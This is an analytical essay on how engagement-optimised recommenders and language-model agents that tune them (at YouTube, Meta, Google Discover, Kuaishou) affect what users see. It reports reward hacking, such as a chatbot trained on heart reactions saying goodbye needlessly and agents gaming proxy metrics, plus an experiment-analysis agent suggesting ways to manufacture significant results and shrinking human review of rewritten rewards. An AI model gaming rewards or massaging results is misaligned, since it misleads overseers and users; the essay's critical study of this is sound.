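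The discussion so far has assumed a fixed supply of posts, but creators respond to ranking. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (2024) models creators who can use tricks that raise engagement at the user's expense. If all users tolerate tricks equally, creators competing for places in an engagement-ranked feed add tricks until the user gets no benefit from the post. Users would then be better off with random recommendations, as long as even a basic post is worth something to them. This isn't always true when users differ in how much they tolerate tricks.

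*The Fault in Our Recommendations* (2024) reaches a more hopeful conclusion. It also finds that optimizing engagement can greatly reduce users' utility, in a model where they repeatedly choose between the recommended items and doing something else. But a platform can show risky items, which a user might love, alongside popular ones. If it gives the future nearly as much weight as the present, it can bring both utility and engagement close to their best possible levels without measuring utility.

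### More capable agents with faulty rewards

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to increase a reward. The agents controlled traffic, set rules during a simulated epidemic, gave insulin to a simulated patient or played the Atari game Riverraid. The researchers wrote nine proxy rewards that differed from the true goals, then made the agents more capable, mainly by making their neural networks 100 to 10,000 times larger.

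For five of the nine proxies, more capable agents did worse on the true goal, and in four of those cases the drop was sudden. One traffic agent controlled cars joining a motorway. Its proxy was the average speed of all vehicles, while the true goal was short journeys. Small networks learned to merge the cars smoothly, but larger ones held them on the ramp, which kept the many cars already on the motorway moving fast.

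Proxy and true reward were positively correlated in most cases, including some where the true reward fell. In terms of the selection model, a positive $r$ measured on today's feed doesn't guarantee a positive $r$ among the posts a stronger model would pick.

The type of mistake seems to have mattered, although nine cases are too few to be sure. Four proxies included the right things with the wrong weights, and larger agents did worse on the intended goal with only one of them. The other five measured the wrong thing or only part of the right one, and larger agents did worse with four of them. Treating engagement as value is a mistake about what to measure, which is more worrying than a weighting mistake such as giving replies too much weight relative to likes.

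These were small networks learning from scratch in simulators, and none of them ranked posts for people. The experiments show that more capability can reverse the effect of a fixed reward, but they don't measure how often this happens in a feed.

### What Twitter's ranking selected for

The sign of $r$ on a real feed has to be measured. Some of the best evidence comes from *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025), an audit of Twitter in February 2023 with 806 American users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the engagement-based feed would have shown each person, hiding them during collection. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order, saying what emotions each one expressed,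 how it made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

The chronological feed already reflects which accounts people choose to follow, so this design addresses the objection that people see angry tweets because they follow angry accounts. The table gives the difference between the engagement-based and chronological feeds in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
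| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader, political tweets | +0.37 |
| Author's hostility to political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of their own political opponents | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

In a study by Milli and colleagues, readers of Twitter's engagement-based feed reported more happiness, but also more anger, sadness and anxiety. The researchers had expected the feed to leave people happier and less angry, because Twitter tested its ranking on whether users came back.

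The last two rows resemble the mixed feed in the selection model, with a slight gain overall and a loss on politics. If that pattern still holds, better forecasts with the same weights would probably increase both the gain and the loss. The audit doesn't test this directly, because it compares engagement ranking with no ranking rather than a weak predictor with a strong one.

The researchers also reordered each person's roughly 20 tweets by whether the person said they wanted to see such tweets, and kept the top ten. This feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but mostly because it left out tweets from the reader's political opponents. Hostility towards those opponents stayed about the same. Showing people what they say they want therefore doesn't necessarily make debate healthier. The 20 or so tweets, half of them already chosen for engagement, may have included few civil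 posts from the other side, so a platform with millions of posts to choose from might do better.

More recent evidence suggests that $r$ depends on the kind of engagement. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) studied 715 American users of X in September and October 2024. The users rated how much they cared about 19 basic values, such as tradition and caring, and a language model labeled the values expressed in posts. The posts from accounts that users followed matched their own values fairly well, with an average rank correlation of 0.30. But the values that X's ranking amplified among those same posts correlated negatively with the user's own (−0.15). The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and a replication found a slight positive match for Republicans.

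The researchers then looked at what people did:

| Action | Match with own values, Democrats | Match with own values, Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Repost | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Like | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Reply | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People seem to like and repost what they agree with, but often reply in order to argue. A ranker that got better at predicting one of these actions could therefore change what users see, even if the weight it gives each action stayed the same. Better predictions of likes and reposts would favour posts that match people's values, and better predictions of replies would bring in more arguments. The reply figures are uncertain because replies made up only 6.8% of a small set of recorded actions, and Epstein and colleagues say their explanation still needs a causal test.

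### Language models that learn to win a reaction

Researchers have also trained language models directly on people's reactions, or on simulated ones. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, write social media posts about news articles. GPT-4o-mini simulated an audience of 20 people with different biographies and chose between two posts at a time. El and Zou then trained the models on the winning posts and, in one version, also trained them to predict the audience's reasons for its choices. They ran similar contests for sales pitches and election messages.

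The result that drew attention was a 7.5% gain in engagement alongside 188.6% more disinformation. It applies only to Qwen, trained with the version of the method that used reasons. Qwen's posts won 57.5% of comparisons with those of the untrained model, and the share containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%, or from about 17 posts in 1,024 to about 49. In one example, an article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing and the trained model's post gave 80. Llama also won more often after the same training, but the share of its posts containing disinformation fell from 7.8% to 5.5%.

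When El and Zou described the simulated readers by age, income and similar traits instead of with biographies, the average rise in disinformation on social media shrank from 71% to 9%. Misleading sales claims and populist election messages increased with both audiences, so those results look more robust. The simulated readers also couldn't check a death toll, as real readers sometimes can. El and Zou tested one trained model on real people, who preferred its product descriptions 56% of the time, but they didn't repeat this test for social media posts.

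Meta has run a similar experiment on real users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a chatbot partly to earn "Love" reactions, the heart emoji that users can attach to a reply. Users give hearts to only about 0.1% of messages. The researchers chose hearts partly because new users who gave more of them were more likely to still be active a week or two later.

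They first trained a model to predict hearts. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the predictor's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual change in hearts. They then used the predictor as part of the reward for a larger model, alongside fixed rewards for helpfulness and safety, and tested each resulting version on at least a million prompts.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
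|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely to get one. The chatbot trained with the most weight on hearts began saying goodbye when users weren't leaving, sometimes turn after turn, which is an example of Goodhart's law in a real product. The heart predictor worked very well on chatbots that hadn't trained on its scores, but became easier to exploit once a chatbot had. Han and colleagues limited the problem by giving hearts a smaller weight.

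Both experiments changed the reward, so neither isolates the effect of better prediction under a fixed objective. They show what optimizing harder for a reaction can do to generated text. A ranker has less freedom because it can only choose among existing posts. It can show a death toll inflated by two only if a post in the pool already contains that number. Even a generative recommender that produces item identifiers is limited to the platform's inventory.

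Training also compounds its gains, which ranking alone doesn't do. Meta's method repeatedly picked the best of four replies and updated the chatbot on it, so each round started from replies that already scored higher. Gains compound this way on a feed only if creators copy what did well, which they do, and language models make copying much easier. A creator who tunes a model on past likes is running El and Zou's experiment with a real audience, and a more accurate ranker would promote the winning posts more reliably. The results for generated text therefore apply to feeds mainly through what people post, and probably with a delay that a two-week A/B test would miss.

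### When better prediction helps users

A ranker with little data about a user will show them whatever is popular, including clickbait that works on the average person. A better model can predict that this user abandons such videos after five seconds and would rather watch someone restore old clocks. The user then gets a better feed even though the objective is the same. New users stand to gain most, and text profiles have already outperformed collaborative filtering for people with little history.

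*Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026), about Netflix, puts this argument in a formal model. When the recommender fails to identify a user's best title, it recommends a popular default instead. Better recommendations move people from the default to titles that suit them more, so they watch more. This is plausible, but the model also gives a recommended title a bonus in the user's decision. Some of the extra viewing comes from people who, without that bonus, would have slightly preferred doing something else to watching their best title. These people gain if the bonus represents time saved on searching, but if it is only a nudge, they would have been better off not watching.

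In live tests, stronger systems have spread attention more widely. *Rethinking ANN-based Retrieval* (2026) reports that, in a seven-day test, a new retrieval method increased exposure by 279% for the least popular items and by 221% for very new ones. Exposure of the most popular items fell by only 2%, so the large increases probably started from a small base. Likes, shares and similar actions rose by 0.08%, and the diversity of what people engaged with rose by 0.30%. In the live test of NEXT, the number of distinct videos shown also rose slightly.

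*LIGE-GR* (2026) describes a test on Instagram Reels in which the system kept six partial lists instead of one while choosing videos. Familiar creators' share of the lists fell by 6.2% and the largest creators' share by 1.2%. One of the tested versions also changed how the system scored a whole list, so better search may not fully explain these declines.

These results count against the idea that better engagement prediction must narrow a feed. Wider exposure isn't necessarily more valuable, though, since an obscure video can be as manipulative as a famous one.

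Companies can also limit how much a better predictor may worsen other outcomes. *SlimPer* (2026) describes a personalization model for Instagram that uses thousands of a person's past actions. The model raised several engagement measures, with a combined effect about ten times that of a typical successful launch, and caused no decline in Meta's measures of integrity, diversity and recency. Such guardrails resemble another of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedies, in which the system may increase its proxy only if everything else people care about stays the same. That remedy works in theory because it covers every attribute the proxy omits, whereas Meta's guardrails can cover only the attributes Meta measures.

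## What happens when AI agents tune the system or rewrite its reward

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell showed that an incomplete proxy can continue to help people if someone keeps revising it. At most companies, engineers make these revisions. YouTube now leaves much of this work to language models, which edit the ranker's code, test the edits on viewers and use the results to choose the next edit. Some edits change the reward that the ranker trains on, so the agents are changing an objective. Whether the change serves a new purpose depends on how engineers set up the agents' search.

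### A ranker inside a search

Wang and colleagues, who built the system at Google, treat the problem as one optimization inside another. The inner one uses reinforcement learning to train the ranker for YouTube's watch page. The ranker learns a function $Q_\theta(s,a)$, which estimates the expected total reward over the long term from showing videos in the order $a$ when the user and the candidate videos are in state $s$. Nothing in this training tests whether the reward formula is a good one.

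The outer optimization tunes the reward like any other setting, selecting the version that produces the ranker with the best launch metrics. A reward that captures what viewers would want on reflection beats a cruder one only if it raises those metrics more. If the two do equally well, the optimization does not favor either, even if one of them would show people much better videos.

### How YouTube's agents work

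Two agents, both using Google's Gemini models, share a journal of past configurations and their results. The offline agent runs every five minutes to propose changes, start training jobs and score the finished ones. The online agent runs once a day and chooses which candidates to test on real viewers.

Wang and colleagues split the offline agent into three personas, each with its own instructions, tools and part of the code. One works on the optimizer (the rule that updates the ranker's parameters during training) and another on the network's architecture. Both can compare candidates by their training loss because the labels stay the same. The third persona rewrites the reward, which takes more steps:

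1. It queries the logs for relationships between signals. For example, it might compare the average watch time of videos that people shared with that of videos they didn't, to support the hypothesis that shared videos yield more watch time.
2. It writes a new reward formula with a short explanation and starts a training job. A typical change affects about ten lines of a file of about a thousand.
3. It scores the trained ranker on a proxy that doesn't depend on the loss. One such proxy is long-watch correlation, which measures how well the ranker's predictions match the videos that people actually watched for longer than a set time. Other options include correlations with retention and with repeat viewing.

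The persona's written objective is to find signals that are "highly predictive of user engagement". Survey answers are among the hundred or so signals and combinations it can consider, but under this objective they are chosen for how well they predict engagement. The proxy may also filter out some kinds of reward before they reach a live test. For example, a reward that favoured short videos with a quick answer would probably get a poor long-watch score. This is an inference, because Wang and colleagues give long-watch correlation only as an example and don't publish the full set of proxies.

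The online agent then ranks the candidates in the journal, trains the best few and assigns them live traffic. It collects the results and shuts down experiments that have fallen out of the top group. Its prompt lists the launch metrics in order of importance and adds guardrails, such as not letting a third metric rise by more than 1%. Engineers only need to present the initial research idea and review the metrics from the live test.

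### The new multiplier

The reward that engineers had written was

$$(\text{factorA}+\text{factorB})\times\text{exprC}$$

and the agent changed it to

$$\text{factor}_{\text{new}}\times(\text{factorA}+\text{factorB})\times\text{exprC}$$

The names hide the signals involved, but Wang and colleagues say that the new factor reflects whether the user is actively engaging with content on the site. They also publish part of its code, which seems to have the form

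$$\text{factor}_{\text{new}}=\max\left(a,\;1-\frac{\max(0,x)}{b}\right)$$

where $x$ is a logged signal, $b$ sets the scale and $a$ is a floor. If so, the factor is a discount. A video gets full credit when $x$ is zero and less as $x$ grows, so $x$ is presumably a sign of inactivity.

For example, suppose the old formula gives 30 points to a video that autoplayed while the viewer did nothing, and 20 to one that the viewer looked for and commented on. If the new factor is 0.5 for the first and 1 for the second, their rewards become 15 and 20, and the ranker learns to prefer the second.

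Many viewers would probably welcome this. Someone who fell asleep during autoplay got little from the last three videos, but the old reward may have counted them as successes. The agent, however, kept the multiplier because of its effect on two launch metrics, one for all of YouTube and one for the surface (the part of the site where the ranker works). The table compares the multiplier with some of the agents' other launches. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

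| Change | YouTube-wide metric | Surface metric |
|---|---|---|
| New optimizer | +0.06% (0.03 to 0.09) | +0.12% (0.05 to 0.19) |
| New architecture | +0.06% (0.02 to 0.11) | +0.14% (0.08 to 0.21) |
| Refined architecture | −0.02% (−0.05 to 0.01) | +0.12% (0.05 to 0.19) |
| New reward multiplier | +0.05% (0.02 to 0.08) | +0.17% (0.13 to 0.22) |
| Tuning the reward's numbers | +0.05% (0.01 to 0.08) | +0.21% (0.13 to 0.29) |

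For the last row, the agent adjusted four numbers in the reward over two weeks, using only live tests. Engineers had previously spent several months trying and failing to find settings that improved both metrics. On the YouTube-wide metric, the agents' improvements beat, on average, 64% of engineers' manual launches from the previous six months. On the surface metric, they beat 73%.

These results are respectable for a mature product, and they are about the same size whether the agent changed the reward or the optimizer. The refined architecture improved the metric for its own surface without a detectable benefit to YouTube as a whole, so some of its gain may have come from viewing that would otherwise have happened elsewhere on the site.

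### Did the agent redefine success?

Wang and colleagues conclude that the agent can "redefine the business logic of success" in ways that traditional optimization can't. This is true if success means the reward used to train the ranker. A session that used to earn 30 points now earns 15, and the agent found a signal that engineers hadn't used.

But the agent's prompt already specified the launch metrics and their order of importance, and nothing in the described setup lets the agent reorder them or add a new one, so it didn't redefine success for YouTube. If the agent found in the logs that people regretted an hour of passive viewing, it could write a reward that discouraged such hours. However, the online agent would promote the resulting ranker only if it also looked likely to raise the launch metrics.

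A better argument for their claim is that the launch metrics are coarse. A new reward could change which videos millions of people see while moving the YouTube-wide metric by only 0.05%, so the agent's choice of reward can pass a launch test as easily as a language model's leanings can. The agent therefore has some discretion over the objective, but no instruction to use it for the viewer's benefit.

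At YouTube, an agent found a new objective for the ranker that served the company's existing objective. The reward changed, and so did the training labels, which are calculated with the reward formula. Wang and colleagues report no change to separate scoring weights. The launch metrics stayed the same, and the agent had no access to the business goal.

### Agents at Meta, Google Discover and Kuaishou

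Meta has an agent that makes the operator's role even clearer. Azhar, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *CORAL*, describe a language model that adjusts a live recommender every three days. It reads statistics about each part of the system, recalls its last three decisions and their measured effects, and proposes new settings. A conventional optimizer then corrects any proposal that would exceed the budget. The task is

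$$\max_s J_t(s)\quad\text{subject to}\quad c_t(s)\le B$$

where $s$ is the set of settings, $J_t$ is the objective in cycle $t$, $c_t$ is the operating cost and $B$ is the budget. The operator sets both the objective and the budget.

In the first deployment, the agent divided a fixed number of candidate slots among a video service's retrieval sources. Its first proposal raised watch time slightly, and its second overcorrected and had no significant effect. After several more cycles, it found an allocation that raised viewing sessions by 0.16% and watch time by 0.15% at no extra serving cost. The agent also made separate allocations for different user groups. For new users with little history, it moved slots to sources that rely on video content and current context, which raised their viewing sessions by 0.23%.

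In the second deployment, on a different service, the agent decided how much computing power to allocate to each group of users, with the goal of cutting costs while keeping engagement steady. It saved millions of dollars a year in capacity, and in a second round it increased those savings by 44%, with no statistically significant change in engagement. Agents of the same design optimized for engagement on one service and for lower costs on the other because Meta's staff had defined the problem differently.

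CORAL doesn't change the ranking logic, though Azhar and colleagues name that as a possible next step. It can still affect what people see, because ranking can only choose from the videos that were retrieved. The agent takes slots away from sources whose videos seldom lead to engaged views. If one of those sources supplied videos that people valued but rarely watched for long, the feed would lose some of them without anyone deciding to remove them. Nobody has reported this happening, but it follows from the way the agent judges sources.

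Google Discover, a feed of articles and other media, lets agents change its scoring weights directly. *AgenticRecTune* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, in which one agent proposes weights and thresholds, a second criticizes the proposals, and others run the tests and record lessons for the next round. The agents learn from live A/B tests rather than offline proxies. Their prompt includes the launch metrics, which the company revises as its priorities shift.

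Those metrics include diversity as well as engagement. When the agents tuned the settings that control the variety of the final list, the diversity metric rose by 3.43% and two engagement metrics rose by 0.21% and 0.29%. When they tuned the weights that combine the ranker's predictions, diversity rose by only 0.06%, while the engagement metrics rose by 0.62% and 0.19%. Agents can evidently improve something other than engagement if people give them a task and a metric for it. Wu and colleagues don't give confidence intervals, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

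The most ambitious of these systems runs at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company. *AgentX* (2026) describes agents that come up with ideas, write the code, run A/B tests and judge the results. In three weeks, they turned 374 ideas into 100 live experiments and ten changes worth launching. Kuaishou says the changes to its main feed increased the time people spend in the app by a cumulative 0.561%.

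One experiment closely resembles YouTube's new reward, but it changed the ranking score. The goal was to increase watch time. An agent suggested also counting "post-consumption value", meaning whether people share, save or replay a video after watching it. Its first formula was

$$S_1 = B_r\,(1+\beta P)$$

where $B_r$ is a base score for relevance, $P$ is the post-consumption value and $\beta$ is a fixed weight. Total watch time rose by 0.021%, which wasn't statistically reliable, and several measures of diversity slipped. The agents' diagnosis was that bait can also get people to share and replay. Their second formula was

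$$S_2 = B_d\,\big(1+\beta(u)\max(P-\tau,0)\big)$$

which ignores any value below a threshold $\tau$ and adapts the weight to how active the user $u$ is. It also replaces the relevance score with a base score aimed at viewing duration, $B_d$. Watch time then rose by 0.071%.

Kuaishou's agents added a signal of lasting value to the score in order to increase watch time. When the first attempt fell short, they tied the rest of the score more closely to duration. Someone who read only the new term might wrongly conclude that Kuaishou had started to rank by lasting value.

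People still have a say in all four systems, though at different points:

| System | What the agents can change | What people set | When a person reviews a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | Optimizer, architecture, reward | Launch metrics and guardrails | After the live test |
| Meta's CORAL | Retrieval shares, computing power per group | Objective and budget | While it runs, as a supervisor |
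| Google Discover | Scoring weights and thresholds | Launch metrics | Before the live test |
| Kuaishou | Ranking formulas, strategies and models | Goal and guardrails | Before an agent writes the code |

Azhar and colleagues expect automated guardrails to replace human supervision gradually as confidence in the agent grows. Kuaishou's guardrails allow trade-offs. They combine several business objectives into one score of long-term value, so a rise in one can offset a drop in another. A change with large benefits can also go ahead after an exception review, even if it causes moderate harm elsewhere.

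*AgentX* also rewrites its own agents' instructions. A language model reads records of past work, proposes a new instruction, and keeps it if the agent then scores higher on a set of replayed tasks. Kuaishou has reported using this on the agents that generate ideas and write code. If the company extended it to the agent that judges A/B tests, the software could influence how success is judged as well as how it is achieved. That would be closer to changing the launch metric than anything YouTube has described.

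### A hundred experiments a week

YouTube's engineers used to run one to ten experiments a week and spent hours on each. The agents run on the order of 100 a week with no engineering time per experiment, and their language-model costs came to about $20,000 over six months. At Kuaishou, each instance of the system ran 12 experiments at once, compared with 1.5 for an engineer. 2.7% of its ideas led to a launch, compared with 5.1% of the engineers' ideas, but it tried so many that it still produced 3.7 times as much additional app time per week.

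Running more tests creates more chances to be fooled by luck. The tuned reward at YouTube is a useful case to work through. Its YouTube-wide interval, from 0.01% to 0.08%, implies a standard error of about 0.018%, which puts the gain of 0.05% about 2.8 standard errors above zero. A useless change would do that well about once in 400 tests. But if an agent tried 100 useless changes, the chance that at least one of them would do so is

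$$1-(1-0.0026)^{100}\approx 0.23$$

The surface gain is about five standard errors above zero, so it is very unlikely to be luck. The YouTube-wide gain is less certain if its interval comes from the same test that was used to pick the best setting. Wang and colleagues don't say how many settings the agent tried or whether they retested the best one, so this calculation shows only that the concern is reasonable. The same concern applies to Kuaishou's total of 0.561%, which probably overstates the lasting effect because it adds up the experiments that came out well.

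Lucky results can also build on each other. *AutoLR* (Zhang, Chen and Xiao, 2026) audited 1,586 offline evaluations by agents that improve the feeds of a NetEase gaming app. When a change scored well enough in a single run, the system kept it and made it the baseline for later experiments. The paper calls the resulting risk a "KEEP ratchet". If an agent tests 100 useless changes and keeps any whose measured gain is more than two standard deviations of the noise, it will keep 2.3 of them on average, each with an apparent gain of about 2.4 standard deviations. The logged gains will then total more than five standard deviations, although the ranker is no better than before.

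The system's option to adjust the threshold for noise was switched off during the audit period. Zhang and colleagues can't tell how much of the recorded progress was real. Engineers at NetEase still choose which candidates go to an A/B test and approve every full launch, so the immediate harm is mostly wasted effort.

Language models that analyse experiments can make the problem worse. *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on data from experiments in which the treatment had no effect. Each model had ten rounds to revise its analysis after seeing the estimated effect, and then reported whether the effect was significant. The models reported a significant effect 11.1% of the time, compared with an expected 5%. Their first analyses, chosen before they saw any results, had a rate of 7.5%, so the repeated search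 explains only part of the excess. When the models had to fix their analysis of each batch of data before seeing its outcomes, the rate fell to 6.8%.

Something similar happened at Meta, where Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues (2026) built an agent that helps staff read the results of A/B tests. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* reports that in a number of sessions the agent suggested ways to manufacture a significant result, such as dropping the days on which the new version did badly. Some users asked it to look for any seven-day period with a significant effect. Such a search would once have taken an analyst hours, but the agent can do it in seconds. Daley and colleagues now audit completed sessions for this, and recommend basing launch decisions on metrics, success criteria and a duration that people set before the experiment starts.

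### Flawed metrics and unread rewards

A large enough retest averages out luck, but if the launch metric gives credit for something worthless, a change that exploits that flaw will pass every retest. A search that tries ten times as many changes is more likely to find such a change. This is an inference from how selection works, and no published study has measured how often it happens with agents in a live feed.

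Meta's engineers ran into a milder version offline. The first agent in *MLE Agents*, which worked on the rankers behind search suggestions, kept changes that improved a measure of click prediction. That measure gave too much weight to trivially easy predictions, such as when people were going straight to something they already had in mind, and improvements on it didn't reliably carry over to real users. Engineers diagnosed the flaw and replaced the measure with one that gives 70% of the weight to what people do after the click.

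With the new measure, the agent tested 1,097 candidates in 31 days and kept 325. Several of the largest gains came from changing how much each forecast counts in the training loss, so here too an agent edited part of a training objective to improve its score on a measure people had chosen. The final model also made the page appear more slowly. The agent didn't raise this trade-off because speed wasn't part of its objective, and engineers found it in the live test. On a form that asks about broader impacts, the paper acknowledges that it doesn't yet discuss risks such as a misspecified reward in comparable detail.

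Agents can also run checks that a busy engineer might skip. In one of Kuaishou's offline experiments, an agent added a gate, a component that controls how much of a signal passes through the network. The accuracy score rose slightly, by 0.0003. But the system had required the agent to state in advance what a working gate would look like in the training log, and the log showed the gate letting almost nothing through, so the system did not record the gain. After a one-line fix, the gate worked and accuracy rose by 0.0022.

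The remaining worry is that fewer people will understand the reward. An engineer who spends months on a formula learns why each term is there and what went wrong without it. At YouTube, the engineer must review the experiment's metrics at the end, which can be done without reading the formula. Rewards will probably accumulate terms that nobody on the team could have justified beforehand, but this is also an inference. Wang and colleagues don't report how closely anyone read the new multiplier before it launched.

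A typical edit by the agents is about ten lines long and comes with a written explanation, and only a few edits are launched. A reviewer could read every launched change to the reward in an afternoon and consider what kind of viewing each would encourage. But the explanation may not give the real reason a change works, so the reviewer would also need to see which videos gained and lost.

Kuaishou's records suggest that reviews currently reject ideas mostly for technical reasons. Of the 268 ideas that failed the checks before coding, 64.7% failed because another experiment was already using the same parameter or because of a similar conflict. Another 14.5% needed data that the system didn't have. Only 1.2%, or about three ideas, failed because the hypothesis was weak or because the change threatened a guardrail or seemed likely to have no effect. The records count each idea under a single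 reason, and most technical reasons take priority over doubts like these, so reviewers may have had such doubts about more ideas.

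## What happens when the ranking goal is changed

The agents at YouTube and Kuaishou rewrote rewards and formulas to improve measures that people had already chosen. Engineers and researchers have also experimented with giving rankers a different goal. These experiments show how much a feed's content depends on its goal and how much engagement a platform might lose by changing it.

### Kuaishou's OneRec and its reward

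Kuaishou's OneRec is a useful first case because its engineers can change the reward without changing the model. *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) describes a generative recommender that replaces separate retrieval and ranking stages with one network. Kuaishou gives every video three codes, from coarse to fine, so that similar videos have similar codes. OneRec recommends a video by producing its codes one after another. A model that handles images and text helps create the codes, but the report leaves combining OneRec with a language model to future work.

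Training starts with about 100 billion examples of videos that Kuaishou showed to its users. The network learns to predict each video's codes from the user's history. Kuaishou's older recommender chose these videos, so the network mostly learns to imitate it. If training stopped here, the model would still have inherited the old system's goal from these examples, even though engineers had never written down a reward. Kuaishou then continues training on recent sessions and discards the half with the shortest play times, which again favours engagement.

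Only the next step, reinforcement learning, uses an explicit reward. OneRec generates a group of videos for each of a small sample of users, and a separate reward model gives each video a score $r_i$. Training compares each score with the rest of the group:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

The model becomes more likely to recommend videos with a positive $A_i$ and less likely to recommend those with a negative one. It can therefore learn to favour videos that the old recommender would have missed.

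Kuaishou's main reward is the P-Score, short for preference score. Its engineers found scoring weights hard to set by hand, so they trained a network to give one number $p$ for each user and video. The main part of its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_k w_k\big[y_k\log p+(1-y_k)\log(1-p)\big]$$

where $y_k$ is 1 if the user took action $k$ and 0 otherwise. The actions include clicks, likes and long views, and the engineers still choose the weights $w_k$.

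The name suggests a measure of what people prefer, but the formula leads back to engagement. If $q_k$ is the true probability of action $k$, the loss is smallest when

$$p=\frac{\sum_k w_k\,q_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

This is the weighted sum from an ordinary ranking formula, divided by a constant. If the weights are the same for every user, a perfectly trained P-Score would rank videos in the same order as that sum. The network may predict better than separate models, but its labels are still recorded behaviour, and the weights are now used to train the reward instead of in the ranking formula.

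In a one-week test on 5% of traffic, OneRec raised the time people spent in the app by 0.54% on Kuaishou and 1.24% on its Lite version. Kuaishou considers even 0.1% significant. But these gains depended on using the reward model a second time, to pick the best of the videos OneRec had generated. Without that step, time in the app rose by only 0.01% and 0.06%, while likes, follows and comments fell on both apps. Most of the gain therefore came from searching harder for videos with a high engagement score, which is consistent with the stronger-optimization view.

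### Rewarding views or a mix of actions

Kuaishou's engineers also tried a simpler reward, the predicted probability that a user will view the video. The table compares these versions of OneRec with Kuaishou's older recommender.

| Videos generated | Reinforcement learning | Watch time | Time in app | Videos viewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | No | +1.62% | −0.10% | −4.18% |
| 32 | Yes | +3.17% | +0.39% | −9.87% |
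| 128 | No | +4.61% | +1.11% | −12.75% |
| 128 | Yes | +5.22% | +1.49% | −15.06% |
| 512 | No | +6.32% | +1.66% | −15.54% |
| 512 | Yes | +5.88% | +1.75% | −13.88% |

People watched for longer but viewed far fewer videos. Most of the drop in views occurred even without reinforcement learning on the view reward. The drop also grew with the number of videos generated, which suggests that the system already used the view forecast to choose among them. Reinforcement learning made the drop larger with 32 or 128 videos and slightly smaller with 512.

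With the P-Score as the reward, reinforcement learning raised watch time by 0.21%, time in the app by 0.26% and the number of videos viewed by 0.17% on the main app. All three also rose on Kuaishou Lite. These figures compare OneRec with a version of itself that lacked the P-Score reward, so they can't be compared directly with the 13% drop from the older recommender. They suggest that a reward built from several actions is less likely to increase one kind of engagement at the expense of another. Kuaishou sees the result as a sign of a better user experience, although all three metrics measure engagement.

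When the engineers used the view reward to train OneRec on its own latest recommendations instead of the pretrained model's, its predicted view rate rose by 5.6%, but its gain in app time rose only from 1.51% to 1.56%. They attribute this to slight reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without achieving what the reward stands for.

Kuaishou changed the reward for a different reason when it found that OneRec was promoting content farms, accounts that mostly repost and clip existing videos. Without extra filters, OneRec showed significantly more of their videos than before. The engineers set a target share for this content and reduced its reward whenever it exceeded the target:

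$$r'_i=\begin{cases}\alpha r_i & \text{if video } i \text{ is from a content farm}\\ r_i & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. If it were 0.5, a farm's clip with a P-Score of 0.30 would count as 0.15 and rank below an original video with 0.20. Exposure to these videos fell by 9.59%, while watch time and time in the app stayed stable. A more capable model had made the problem worse under the engagement reward, and changing the reward reduced it, though only modestly.

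### The same network with different rewards

*OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a later experiment that compares a reward model like OneRec's, a reward based on how long people actually watched, and a combination of the two. This comparison is cleaner because the versions share a redesigned network and differ mainly in their reward.

Long videos naturally collect more watch time, so the second reward compares each play with the same user's earlier plays of videos of similar length. If $p_i$ is the new play time and $P$ is the set of earlier ones, the score is

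$$q_i=\frac{|\{p_j\in P : p_j\le p_i\}|}{|P|}$$

If a user watches 40 seconds of a one-minute video, and their earlier plays of similar videos were mostly shorter, the video gets a high score. The system counts the top-scoring quarter of videos in each training batch as +1, unless the user gave negative feedback. It counts videos the user disliked as −1 and ignores the rest.

The table shows the results on Kuaishou's main app, relative to the first OneRec.

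| Measure | Reward model | Watch-time reward | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time in app | +0.269% | +0.299% | +0.283% |
| Likes | +6.552% | +2.435% | +7.010% |
| Follows | +7.265% | +2.007% | +8.458% |
| Comments | +15.472% | +0.944% | +8.763% |

Kuaishou concludes that the reward model raises interactions more and the watch-time reward raises time in the app more. The claim about interactions is convincing, because comments rose by 15% with the reward model and by less than 1% with the watch-time reward. The claim about time in the app rests on a difference of 0.03 percentage points, well below the 0.1% that Kuaishou treats as significant. A company that chose launches by time in the app could therefore pick either reward, even though people behaved quite differently under the two. Some of that difference in behaviour may come from the training data, since the reward model scored newly generated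 videos while the watch-time reward used videos that people had already seen.

Kuaishou argues that user feedback avoids reward hacking because it "directly" reflects users' real preferences. Using this feedback does remove one source of error, the reward model's mistakes. But apart from rare dislikes, the feedback in this experiment is watch time, and as with any other engagement label, it is hard to tell from watch time whether users enjoyed a video or regretted watching it.

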